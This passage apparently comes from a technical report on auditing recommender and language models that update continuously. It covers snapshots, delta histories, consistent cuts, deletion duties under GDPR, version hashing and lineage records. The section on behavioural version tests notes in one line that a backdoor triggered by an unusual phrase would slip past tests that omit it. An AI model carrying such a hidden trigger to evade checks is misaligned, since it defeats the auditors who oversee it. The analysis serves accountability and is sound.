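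Other measurements vary just as widely. In a live test of Kraken, a frozen model lost 4.7 percent of its AUC within an hour, while one updated every five minutes held steady. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large recommendation model at Meta lost just over 0.6 percent in accuracy when it was seven hours out of date. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that never updates with one that updates every ten minutes. Over an hour, the frozen model's AUC was 0.19 percent lower on one public advertising dataset and 2.24 percent lower on Criteo's. The Criteo figure is about six times the gap that Liu and colleagues found on the same data, so these results depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

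Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.07 percent raised revenue by 0.4 to 2.4 percent. A rule that froze a recommender for a day while auditors examined it could therefore be expensive for the company. Requiring the company to save a copy of the model it was serving would avoid this cost, because the live model could keep changing.

### What a failed server takes with it

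Monolith takes snapshots so that training can continue after a machine fails. Liu and colleagues expected to need them often to keep pace with the updates, but found almost no loss of quality with daily snapshots, which they explain with a short calculation.

Suppose 1,000 servers each store part of the model's weights, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of failing on any given day. One server then fails every ten days on average. If the service has 15 million daily users and spreads their rows evenly, each server holds the rows of 15,000 users. A failed server restarts from its last snapshot, so these users, 0.1 percent of the total, lose up to a day of updates. On average, 0.01 percent of users lose updates each day.

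This has a negligible effect on the quality of the model as a whole. The other 99.9 percent of users keep their current rows, and the affected users get yesterday's rows, which still predict their tastes fairly well. The dense weights on the failed server also revert by up to a day, but they are a thousandth of the total and change slowly.

The average doesn't help someone asking about one of the 15,000. If a user wants to know why the app showed her gambling advertisements all afternoon, the server may have lost the numbers an auditor would need. At the same failure rate, the chance that a given user's server fails at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9999^365, or about 3.6 percent, which comes to roughly 540,000 of the 15 million users. Even if a user's server never fails, the auditor has only a partial record, because a daily snapshot saves one value of her row per day and later updates overwrite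 the values in between.

Some copies of the lost rows probably survive for a while on the serving servers. This is an inference from the published design, as Liu and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose a user's row is a single number, which is 0.2 in the midnight snapshot. By 3 p.m. her viewing has raised it to 0.6, and Monolith has pushed the new value to a serving server. At 3:05 p.m. the training server fails and restarts with 0.2. The serving server keeps using 0.6, because Monolith pushes only rows that training has changed. At 6 p.m. she watches another video, training moves the row from 0.2 to 0.25, and the next push overwrites the 0.6.

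For almost three hours, the only copy of the row behind her recommendations is on the serving server, and after that there may be no copy at all. If she had stayed away from the app, the 0.6 could have lasted much longer. An operator who acted quickly could save the row but could not resume training from it exactly. *WeiPS* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2020) points out that training often relies on auxiliary numbers, such as running averages of past changes, that a serving copy does not need. The training examples from that day should still exist in the queue or in long-term storage, unless the operator has deleted them. Retraining on them could bring the row close to 0.6, within the limits of any replay.

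### What other systems keep consistent

Kraken keeps the parts of the served model much closer in age than Monolith does. It sends each changed row to the serving side immediately and all the dense weights every few seconds. By default, however, it does not preserve the order of training. Its machines train asynchronously because Xie and colleagues found this faster and more robust when machines fail.

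Kraken also gives up rows when its memory fills. It scores each ID at regular intervals by the rule

new score = (1 − β) × old score + β(r × c₊ + c₋),

where c₊ and c₋ are the numbers of recent examples with and without a positive reaction such as a click, r gives extra weight to the positive ones, and β sets how fast old activity fades. The lowest-scoring rows go first, so the survival of one row depends on how active all the other IDs have been. Engineers can exempt some types of ID, and Xie and colleagues report that keeping all user rows improved accuracy. Some video rows, by contrast, expire after two days, since many videos get no more views by then. An auditor who arrived a week after a complaint might therefore find the row of the user who complained but not that of the video.

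Kuaishou's training system Persia, by contrast, combines synchronous and asynchronous training for models with up to 100 trillion weights, which take up at least 200 terabytes. Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Persia*, found that asynchronous training hurts accuracy when the machines all change the same weights, as they do in the dense network. Persia therefore trains the dense network synchronously, with all the processors combining their changes before any of them continues. It trains the embedding rows asynchronously because two machines seldom change the same row at once.

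Persia's failure recovery follows the same division. If a program that stores embedding rows crashes, it restarts with the rows still in memory. If a machine that fetches rows for training fails, Persia abandons the examples it was holding. If one of the processors training the dense network fails, all of them discard their current weights and return to the last checkpoint. The embedding rows apparently do not go back with them. If so, training continues with old dense weights and newer rows, a combination that no checkpoint contains.

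WeiPS, built at the Chinese social network Weibo, allows its serving copies to hold different values briefly. It sends changes through a queue that each copy reads at its own pace, usually within seconds. This is called eventual consistency, because the copies all reach the same values once they have caught up. Within any ten seconds, 90 percent or more of the updates are to rows that have already changed in that time, so WeiPS can combine them and send only the latest value of each row, which means that many of the states the model passes through in training are never used to serve anyone.

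With each checkpoint, WeiPS saves its current position in the queue, so a restored copy can read the later changes and catch up. This record would be very useful in an audit. In principle, an auditor could restore a checkpoint and apply the later changes up to the moment of a disputed decision, provided that Weibo had stored the whole queue. The auditor would also need to know about rollbacks. WeiPS checks its predictions on new examples before training on them, and if the results get bad enough it can switch automatically to an earlier version, so the model serving users in the afternoon may be older than the one that served them that morning.

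Meta's QuickUpdate leaves most changed rows out of its regular updates. Matam and colleagues found that 58 percent of a large production model changes within ten minutes, which is too much to send to hundreds of servers around the world. Every ten minutes, QuickUpdate sends all the dense weights but only the 5 percent of rows that recent training has affected most. It sends a full update every six hours. This transfers an average of 43.6 percent of the model's size per hour, compared with 600 percent for a full copy every ten minutes. In tests on recorded data, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.01 percent.

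Over six hours, these small updates reach only 7.3 percent of rows because they keep returning to the same active ones. Just before the next full update, the served values of the other 92.7 percent are nearly six hours old, although training has since changed many of them. Monolith has the opposite pattern, with rows that are almost current and dense weights that can be a day old.

QuickUpdate's served model differs from the trained one even after a full update. Meta rounds the numbers to save space and leaves out rows that training has barely touched, which can halve the size of the tables. An ID without a row cannot get one until the next full update. QuickUpdate also replaces values while the server is answering requests, so one prediction may combine rows from before and after an update. Meta has little reason to prevent this, because a partly updated model predicts better than the old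 one. Replacing 30 percent of the weights brings 54 percent of the improvement, and replacing 70 percent brings about 94 percent. An auditor might therefore be unable to determine which values a given prediction used, even with a log of the exact version number of every update.

### What has changed since

Kraken and WeiPS were already pushing updates within seconds in 2020. The systems described in 2025 and 2026 differ from them mainly in keeping their deployed state in more places, some of which hold the output of other models.

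Kuaishou's advertising system is an example. It first uses a fast model to pick candidates from a huge catalogue, then a slower and more accurate model to rank them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CS3*, improved the fast model by giving it a running average of the ranking model's internal output for each user and item:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest output.

After ten updates, the original average still makes up about 11 percent of the value. By then Kuaishou may have replaced the version of the ranking model that produced that average, since both models keep learning. It often takes about 30 minutes to go from showing an item to serving weights trained on the reaction to it.

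The averages are stored on a separate embedding server, because the server that holds the fast model's weights cannot share data with other models. A snapshot of the weights would therefore miss the averages, and an auditor who ran the saved model without them would get different candidates. Kuaishou is unlikely to stop using the averages, given their effect on revenue. In live tests on 10 percent of traffic, CS3 raised advertising revenue by 8.4, 1.4 and 2.2 percent in three parts of the business. In the first of these, adding the averages increased the gain from 1.7 to 7.9 percent.

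Training data can also come from other models. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* describes a system at Kuaishou that samples valuable users, including some who have not reacted to anything, and has a reward system estimate how much different advertisements would be worth. It then trains on these estimates as well as on real clicks. In *TAGR*, the reward model keeps learning from the same live stream as the recommender. To be able to replay such training, the operator would have to log what users did and also record each estimate or save the reward model at every stage.

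Some products now combine models that learn at different speeds. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model for Kuaishou's live streams that trains continuously on 30-second windows of data. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that is too slow to answer requests in real time, so it prepares recommendations in advance. It learns from each day's activity, and a ranking model merges its suggestions with those of a real-time recommender. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that processes users' histories in advance and stores the results, which cuts the slowest response times by 71 to 91 percent. Its recommendations get worse if the stored results are out of date. To reconstruct one recommendation from such a system, an auditor would need to know how old each model and stored result was at the time.

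LiveUpdate, a more radical proposal by Yu and colleagues (2025), trains on the serving machines themselves. Each machine has a small adapter for its embedding tables and trains it on the requests it has just handled. The machines exchange their changes at intervals. If several have changed the same row, the system keeps the value from the highest-numbered machine and discards the others. Every hour, a full update from the central training system limits how far the machines can drift.

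In between, two machines can give different answers to the same request, and the central system has never held either machine's adapter. Each machine keeps its training examples for only ten minutes. In tests on an eight-machine cluster with public and ByteDance data, the method increased the AUC by up to 0.24 percent over ordinary updates. If companies adopt it widely, an auditor will need to know which machine answered a request as well as when.

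*USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system that makes ByteDance's past recommendations easier to reconstruct. It has run since 2024 on products including TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. ByteDance needed it because its recommenders went from using the last 50 or so actions of each user in 2023 to up to 100,000 in 2025, and saving the full history with every request became too expensive. The company still had to know what the model had seen, because models do worse in live use if their training data includes information that was not available at the time of the recommendation.

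For each request, USDB saves only the most recent part of the history, along with the time range and a number that marks the latest data that had arrived. Suppose the model saw a user's actions from minutes 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, while those from minutes 4 and 5 were delayed by a slow network. A later search by time would return all seven. USDB also numbers actions in order of arrival, so it can leave out the two late ones and return only the five the model saw.

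This works only as long as the older records are kept. At the end of each period, usually a day, USDB merges a user's actions on the same item, for instance by keeping only the longest watch time. If the recorded watch time was 2 when the model made its recommendation and later rose to 5, the merged record contains only the 5. An auditor could recover the 2 only from the detailed records or an older merged version, and each application decides how long to keep its detailed records. The data is also internal to ByteDance, so researchers who audit TikTok from outside can't use it. With ByteDance's cooperation, an auditor could recover the history behind a disputed recommendation, but would still need a copy of the weights the model used to turn that history into a ranking.

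## What a saved copy of the system can prove

The most direct way for an auditor to get old weights is to load a snapshot, a saved copy of the deployed state at one moment. Loading it requires no training, so it avoids the difficulties of a rebuild. An event log, by contrast, records the inputs that changed the system but does not contain the state itself.

Companies make most snapshots to recover from crashes. For that they need only the latest copy, and small errors in it do little harm. An auditor needs a copy of the system as it was when it answered a particular request, perhaps months ago, and a small error in that copy could change the answer.

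What a copy can prove also depends on which machines it comes from. *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (2026) reports that when Meta publishes its recommenders to the serving machines, it leaves out the data that determines which embedding rows the trainer deletes, because serving machines never delete rows. An auditor could use such a copy to reproduce a prediction, but not to find out why a row later disappeared.

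### Copying many servers at once

A large model is spread across many machines, which cannot all save their parts at the same instant. Suppose server A holds an advertiser's unspent budget of €100, and server B, which holds the money assigned to a campaign, starts at €0. A saves its state and then transfers the €100 to B, which saves its state after the money arrives. Together, the two copies show €200, although the system never held more than €100.

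In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid such impossible states without stopping the system. If the copy shows that one server has received a message, it must also show that another has sent it. Computer scientists call a copy that meets this condition a consistent cut. The method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's normal work:

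1. One server saves its state and immediately sends a marker to every server it communicates with.
2. A server that receives its first marker saves its own state at once and sends markers on in the same way.
3. Each server also saves any messages that reach it from another server after it has saved its own state but before that server's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.

In the example, A's marker travels ahead of the money, so B saves its state before the €100 arrives and the total is correct. The method requires that messages between two servers arrive in the order they were sent and none are lost.

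Chandy and Lamport point out that even a consistent cut may show a state that never occurred. Suppose A changes one row at noon and, a second later, B independently changes a different row. The copy may include B's change but not A's. The system was never in that state, though it could have been if B had made its change first.

Such a copy is still reliable for properties that stay true once they become true, such as "the trainer has used this person's record." If the property holds in the copy, it was true by the time the last server finished saving, and if it doesn't, it was still false when the first server began saving. But the copy cannot prove that one row was 0.6 at the same moment another was 0.2, and a recommendation may depend on that combination.

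Some newer backup systems give up consistency to save space. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves each layer of a language model only when it has changed enough since its last save, which for most layers is about every 200 training steps. After a crash, the system combines the latest copy of each layer and continues training. In tests, the error measure used in training stayed within 0.54 percent of its value in an uninterrupted run, and the checkpoints took up as little as a twenty-second of the space other systems needed.

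Saving a model's layers at different steps is an excellent trade-off for crash recovery, but the resulting copy is poor evidence for an audit. If one layer comes from step 4,000 and another from step 4,180, the copy represents a model that never existed. If training crashes and resumes from that copy, however, the combined model becomes the actual starting point for all later training, so an auditor would need to know that the recovery took place.

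### Saving only what changed

*Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Facebook, now Meta, that instead pauses training while every machine copies its part of a recommender from its GPUs into ordinary memory. The pause lasts up to seven seconds every half-hour, less than 0.4 percent of training time. The system also tells the machines that read the training data exactly how many batches to supply before each pause, so no examples are left waiting in a queue. The copy therefore records a state the trainer was actually in and how much of the data it had used. This works because all the processors finish each training step together, which gives the system a natural stopping point that asynchronous systems such as Kraken lack.

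Moving the copies to permanent storage was harder, because the models took up terabytes and hundreds of them were in training at once. But only about 26 percent of one large model changed in any half-hour. Check-N-Run therefore makes differential checkpoints. It saves one full copy and then only the rows that change. Eisenman and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Each checkpoint contains every row that has changed since the full copy. Recovery needs only the full copy and the latest checkpoint, but the checkpoints grow from 25 percent of the model's size to over 50 percent after ten intervals.
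- Each checkpoint contains only the rows that have changed since the previous one. The checkpoints stay small, but recovery needs all of them. After 11 intervals, they took up almost four times the size of the model.
- The system saves every change since the last full copy, but makes a new full copy when this looks cheaper than continuing.

Facebook used the last method by default. If the checkpoints since the last full copy had sizes S₁ to Sᵢ, as fractions of the model, the system makes a new full copy when

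1 + S₁ + S₂ + … + Sᵢ ≤ (i + 1) × Sᵢ.

The left side estimates how much data the system would write if it started again with a full copy, and the right side is the least it would write if it continued. After checkpoints of 25, 35 and 40 percent, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 1.6, so the system continues. In the tests, it made a new full copy at the eighth interval.

Once the operator saves a new full copy, recovery no longer requires the earlier files, and the operator can delete them. This saves space but loses the history. Saving only the changes since the previous checkpoint takes more space because the operator must keep the whole chain of files to recover the system, and an auditor would want that chain kept.

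Check-N-Run also rounds the numbers it saves. With two bits per number, each row can hold only four different values. If a row's values range from −1 to 1 and the four levels are evenly spaced, a weight of 0.6 comes back as 0.33. Facebook's limit for lost accuracy was 0.01 percent. Two-bit copies stayed within this limit if training restarted once, and four-bit copies if it restarted up to 20 times. Together, rounding and differential saving cut the data written by a factor of 6 to 17 and the storage needed by a factor of 2.5 to 8. Ordinary lossless compression saved at most 7 percent.

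An auditor who restores a copy saved with rounded weights gets roughly the original values, but their hash will not match that of the originals. If a loan applicant's original score was just below the approval threshold, the rounding could turn a refusal into an approval.

Newer methods for language models can save changes exactly. The trainer typically stores each weight in a 32-bit format, while the machines that generate text use a coarser 16-bit copy. Near 1, the 16-bit format can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but no value between them. If training moves a weight from 1 to 1.003, the 16-bit copy stays at 1. It changes to about 1.0078 if another update moves the trainer's weight to 1.006.

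*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. For a model with 7 billion weights, one set of changes was about 108 megabytes and a full copy was 14 gigabytes, so about 130 sets of changes fit in the space of one full copy. The method stores each changed weight's new value instead of the difference, so restoring a state requires no arithmetic and introduces no rounding. Checksums confirmed that the restored weights were identical to the trainer's 16-bit version.

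The storage saving does not extend to the trainer's state. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that each update changed under 1 percent of a model's 16-bit weights but over 99 percent of its 32-bit weights. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) reports that a simple differential method reduced the storage needed for training checkpoints by only 34.4 percent. A company can therefore record the model it served in little space, which is enough to test an old decision, but it would need a much larger copy to resume training exactly from that moment. The saving also depends on the very small updates made in reinforcement learning, and may be smaller for other kinds of training.

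### What a full history would cost

Monolith gives a rough idea of the cost for a recommender. At the 400 megabytes a minute in the example from Liu and colleagues, keeping every delta (the changed rows in one push) would take

400 MB × 1,440 minutes = 576 GB a day.

If the whole model takes 4 terabytes, a full copy every minute would take 5,760 terabytes a day. One full copy a day plus all the deltas would take about 4.6 terabytes, less than a thousandth as much, and would still let an auditor restore the embedding rows for any minute.

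The operator already sends these deltas across its network, so it would just need to save them, along with the daily push of dense weights, any deletions, and the table that links each ID to its row. In one video model in Meta's system, a post's row expires after 24 hours and its space can be reused for other posts. Without the ID table from the moment being audited, an auditor could mistake one video's numbers for another's.

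Monolith's figure may be far too low for other systems. It implies that at most 0.3 percent of a 4-terabyte model changes in half an hour, whereas Facebook measured 26 percent. At Facebook's rate, half-hourly deltas would take about 50 terabytes a day. In the Meta model that Matam and colleagues studied, 58 percent changed every ten minutes. At that rate, ten-minute deltas for a 4-terabyte model would take 334 terabytes a day, more than half the storage needed for full copies at the same interval.

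At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one full copy and 90 days of deltas would cost about $1,100 a month at Monolith's rate and about $600,000 a month at the rate of Meta's model. Some models are much larger than 4 terabytes, and Yu and colleagues write that industrial recommenders can reach petabytes. To reduce the cost, an operator could keep every delta for the few weeks in which most complaints arrive, and only daily copies after that.

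### Which records answer which questions

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after an error or harm, organisations often cannot determine which version was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. Better records help answer some of an auditor's questions more than others. The table assumes that the auditor can test the current system and, in every column except the first, has a record of the disputed request.

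| Question | No record | Event log | Periodic snapshots | Full delta history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the system make this decision? | Unknown | Known only if replay works | Approximate, unless a snapshot matches the moment | Testable on the state that made it |
| How would it have treated another person? | Only the current system can be tested | Testable after replay, or estimated by retraining | Testable for the snapshot's date | Testable for the moment of the decision |
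| When did the fault begin? | Unknown | Suspicious events have dates, but their effects are uncertain | Between two snapshots | At a particular update |
| Which data caused it? | Unknown | Testable by replaying without the suspect data | Only the period can be narrowed down | Shows which weights changed, but not why |
| Does it persist? | Test the current system | Test the current system | Compare the current system with old copies | Compare, and see when later updates removed it |

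A delta history is the best record for answering the first three questions, but it cannot replace an event log. If a row jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at 3 p.m., the delta shows the jump but not whether a real viewer or a fake account caused it. An auditor who has both records can find the update in the deltas, look up the events that led to it and, within the usual limits of replay, repeat a few minutes of training without those events.

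An auditor can find when a fault began by testing the system's state in the middle of the period, then repeatedly halving the part in which the fault must have begun. Over ninety days, or 129,600 minutes, 17 tests are enough to find the minute. With daily snapshots, seven tests are enough to find the day. This works only if the fault persists once it appears. A fault that comes and goes could lead the auditor to the wrong time, and the auditor would have to test many more states.

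Finding out how the system would have treated another person requires a working copy of it. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that even a perfect record of a decision cannot show what the system would have done with a different input. Testing the system's replacement is a poor substitute. They compared four language models' answers to 50 approve-or-decline cases. When they replaced one model with the successor its host recommended, 19 of the 50 decisions changed, 18 of them from approval to refusal. Repeating the same case on the same model changed the decision in only about 2 percent of cases. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the successor had more room to reason before answering. Still, an auditor testing the new model could easily see a clear refusal for someone the old model approved.

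### What the weights leave out

Even with the exact weights, an auditor can't explain a recommendation without knowing which items the system could choose from. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the social network's For You timeline through the code that X published in 2025. For each timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, fetches information about them from other services, scores them and removes some. The audit found 13 points where the running code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published.

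An auditor who has every weight can still get the wrong timeline if one setting is wrong. X's code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it. Suppose a post from a followed account scores 0.5 and one from an unfollowed account scores 0.6. A factor of 0.75 lowers the second score to 0.45, so the followed account's post comes first. A factor of 0.9 lowers it only to 0.54, so the unfollowed account's post comes first.

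The candidate posts matter just as much, because the ranking model may prefer post A to post B even though a user saw B at the top. The system may have removed A as spam, or the user may have already seen it. X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts. The operator should save those labels, because Grok might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again.

Other systems have similar dependencies. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, requires the operator to keep each old model with its input definitions and calibration. Calibration adjusts the raw output, for instance by lowering a predicted probability from 30 to 20 percent because earlier predictions were too high. Without its calibration, a saved model would give the wrong forecast.

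The operator of a recommender therefore needs to save at least the request and its time, the candidates, their feature values, the outputs of other models, the settings (including any experiment the user was part of) and any random choices. This can take far more space than the weights. If each of 1,700 candidates has 1,000 features of four bytes each, one request takes 6.8 megabytes. At 100 million requests a day, that is 680 terabytes, over a thousand times the size of Monolith's deltas. Saving only an eight-byte ID for each candidate would take about 1.4 terabytes a day, but the operator would then need another way to recover the features, as ByteDance has for users' histories. The operator could also save complete records for a random sample of requests. A sample is enough to estimate how often a fault occurred, but it will rarely include the request that someone complains about.

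A saved copy can also contain things the system did not use. X's release includes code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer runs. That code contains 36 references to parameters that an auditor could mistake for live settings. Before relying on any part of a saved copy, an auditor should check that the system used that part.

### Old states and the duty to delete

These archives contain a lot of information about people, who may have a right to have it deleted. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a company to erase her personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for legal claims.

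The EU's AI Act offers little support for keeping old weights on the first ground. Ku and Siddiqui explain that providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years and automatically generated logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires them to keep a working copy of the model. A company might rely on the exception for legal claims to preserve the state behind one disputed decision, but it would probably find it harder to justify archiving everyone's data in case of future disputes.

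Regulators disagree about whether weights count as personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so storing one is not in itself data processing under the GDPR. People's rights would then apply to the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that each model needs its own assessment. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board added that regulators could order a company to delete a model it had developed unlawfully. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission had already required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models developed using its users' photos.

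The Hamburg argument about language models fits a recommender's embedding tables much less well. *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* describes a Meta video model with about 3 billion monthly users and a table designed to give each user a separate row. Such a row is a list of numbers about one identifiable person's behaviour, linked to that person's ID, so it is very likely personal data. A full delta history might contain hundreds of versions of the row from a single day.

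Deleting a row is easy, but it does not remove her influence on the videos' rows or the dense weights. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that influence too. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without her data. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data, but it can be hard to tell whether they have worked. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) examined 263 published models that store running averages of past inputs alongside their weights. Tests of unlearning compare a model from which some data has supposedly been removed with one that was never trained on it, but the developers had not recorded which data produced either model's averages. In one example, recalculating the averages changed the test result by 2.47 percentage points.

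Unlearning in the live model also does not change archived copies. If a company removes a person's data in June and rolls back to a snapshot from May, her data is back in use. Unlearning her data in the archived copies too would prevent this, but it would destroy evidence. In the one-weight model described earlier, one listener's play raises w from 0 to 0.5, and the service recommends the song because w is above 0.3. If the company removes the listener's play from the saved copy, w returns to 0, and an auditor who tested that copy would conclude that the service had not recommended the song.

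The company can partly solve this problem by encrypting each user's archived rows with a separate key and destroying the key when she asks for deletion. Nobody can then read her rows, and the rest of the archive and the hashes of the encrypted files stay the same. Encryption cannot separate out her influence on the shared weights, so the company would still have to decide whether to keep those weights.

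Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone with a complaint can ask the company to keep her data after the company no longer needs it, if she needs it for a legal claim. This could protect her own row and the record of her request. But her recommendation also depended on weights trained partly on other users' data, and some of those users may ask for deletion before her case is over.

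## Version identity and lineage

An archive of old states is useful only if an auditor can find the state that made a disputed decision. Version names are a poor guide because an operator can change a system without changing its name. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for one of its Mistral language models to a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from outside the company (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026), and the company's public changelog confirmed it.

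Auditors can decide whether two states count as the same version by checking whether their bits are identical, whether they behave alike within a set tolerance, or whether the same approved update rule produced both.

### Same bits

The bit test relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is typically 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor can therefore compare two 4-terabyte models by comparing two 64-character strings.

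The deployed state has many parts, so the operator has to hash each one and then hash the list of results. Anything missing from the list can change unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which X's chatbot, Grok, ran with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. A hash of the weights alone would not have detected any of these changes.

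An auditor cannot tell from two different hashes how much the versions differ. Slightly changing one weight, replacing the whole model, and saving the same embedding rows in a different order each produce an unrelated hash.

### Same behaviour

The behaviour test compares outputs instead. Suppose a credit model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Leaving randomness aside, two states S and S′ count as the same version if

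(1/N) Σ |F(S, x) − F(S′, x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over N test applications and ε is the largest average difference allowed.

Small differences can add up. If ε is 1 point and each daily update raises every score by 0.5, each day's model counts as matching the one before it, but after 30 days the scores are 15 points higher. The auditor can prevent this by comparing every new state with a fixed reference, such as the last approved state. The third update would then fail because its scores would be 1.5 points above the reference.

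An average can also hide a large change for a few people. If one applicant in 200 loses 100 points and everyone else's score stays the same, the average difference is only 0.5 points. A backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase would not show up unless the phrase was in the test set.

### Same update rule

Under the rule test, every state that an approved update procedure produces belongs to the same system. People use "system" in this sense when they talk about "the YouTube recommender" as one thing that has existed for years. The law has its own tests for when a change is substantial, but an auditor can use the rule test just to check whether anyone altered the procedure.

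The weakness is that one rule can lead to very different states. In the one-weight model, the same rule moves w close to 1 after a long run of plays and close to 0 after a long run of skips. The approval also has to cover the source of the data. If a lender starts training its credit model on applications from another country, the model's decisions may change even though its code stays the same.

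### Four hard cases

A model that changes every minute goes through 525,600 states a year. These are all different versions under the bit test, too many for anyone to approve by hand, but a single version under the rule test. Most neighbouring states will also count as the same version under the behaviour test, although the January and December states may differ too much from each other to do so.

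When each user has a separate adapter, many versions of the system exist at once. If B is the shared base model and A_u is a user's adapter, that user's deployed state is (B, A_u). An operator with 10 million users could publish the correct hash of B and still tell a user very little about the system that answers her requests. The rule test has the same problem because one procedure trains all the adapters. To test behaviour, the auditor has to sample the adapters. If 1 percent of them are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty adapter. The same difficulty arises with an agent's memory when each user has a different set of notes.

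Operators often test two models on different groups of users and then merge the models. Suppose each model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, where a is 2 and b is 0.5 in the first model, and a is 0.5 and b is 2 in the second. Both models return the input unchanged. If the operator averages the weights, a and b both become 1.25, and the merged model returns 1.5625 times the input. The two original models pass the behaviour test against each other, but the merged model fails it against both. It passes the rule test only if the approved procedure allowed this kind of merging.

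After a rollback, all three tests can mislead an auditor. Suppose an operator serves states 1, 2 and 3, finds a fault in state 3, goes back to state 1 and trains it on newer data to produce state 4. The restored weights have the same hash as before, but a recommender usually keeps its record of what users have done since state 1 was last served, so the deployed state as a whole may be new. State 4 may behave much like state 3 and come from the same update rule. An auditor could also assume from the numbering that state 4 descends from state 3, when it descends from state 1. To trace the descent correctly, the auditor needs a record of how the states are related.

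### Lineage as a graph

An operator can keep this record, the system's lineage, as a graph. Each state is a node, and an arrow points to it from each of its parents, the states the operator made it from. A merged model has two parents. If the operator rolls the system back and trains it further, a new arrow starts from the older state.

Suppose a lender makes six states of a credit model:

- **A** is the starting model, which the lender trained on last year's applications.
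- **B** is A after further training on March's applications.
- **C and D** are test arms that both start from B, and each trains on half of April's applications.
- **E** is the average of C and D.
- **F** is B after further training on May's applications, because the lender found a fault in E and rolled back.

To find the data that went into a state, the auditor follows the arrows backwards and collects the data at each node:

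all data(F) = May's data + all data(B) = May's data + March's data + last year's data.

The list does not include April's applications, so an applicant from April can learn that F never trained on her record. Her application may still have influenced F indirectly if E decided who got a loan in May, and therefore whose repayments the lender could observe.

Each node needs at least five fields, and the absence of any one leaves a particular question open.

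| Field | Entry for F | Question the auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent state | Hash of B | Did April's applications help train F? |
| Data range | Log entries 40,001 to 52,000 | Did F train on a particular May applicant's record? |
| Code | Version 7 of the training program | Does a known bug in version 7 affect F? |
| Configuration | Learning rate, seed, list of inputs | Did F use applicants' postcodes? |
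| Approval | Name, date and test results | Who released F, and did they know about the fault in E? |

The entry for the data range follows CMU's slides in identifying data by its position in a database that only allows additions. The slides also recommend recording the version of every other model involved and logging each prediction with its date, model version, inputs and output. Without the prediction log, an auditor could not tell whether E or F refused a particular loan, even with a perfect graph.

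Lineage records are small enough to store. At one kilobyte per node, a model that changes every minute would produce about 526 megabytes of them a year, less than a thousandth of what Monolith's deltas take up in a day. Ten million adapters that each change daily would produce 10 gigabytes a day.

Filling in the fields is harder. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin et al., 2021) examines thousands of pipelines at Google, each a series of programs that prepares data and trains and releases models. Engineers cannot document work on that scale by hand. CMU's slides describe Goods, a Google tool that uses system logs to identify automatically which datasets a program used. This requires the company's systems to be fairly uniform. With ModelDB, a simpler tool, developers decide what to log and when.

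*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) finds that several tracking platforms mainly record hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With such a platform, the lender's configuration field might be complete but its data field nearly useless. If a program had replaced missing incomes with the average income, an auditor might not be able to tell which applicants' incomes were real. The paper's method would let the auditor identify them, because it traces individual records through each step of data preparation.

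### What signed records and append-only logs prove

An operator who controls the lineage records could rewrite them after a complaint. A digital signature gives some protection. The operator signs a record's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. But the operator could still sign a different record later and destroy the original.

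To prevent this, the operator can use an append-only log, which links each record to the one before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), record_n),

where H is the hash function and h_n is the hash stored with record n. If the operator alters record 500, its hash and every later hash change.

An operator who alters a record could recalculate all the later hashes, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent one. If a regulator received h_1000 on 1 June, the operator can no longer alter, remove or insert anything among the first 1,000 records without being caught. The date also shows that the operator wrote those records by 1 June. Auditors should compare the hashes they receive with one another, because a dishonest operator could keep a separate log for each auditor.

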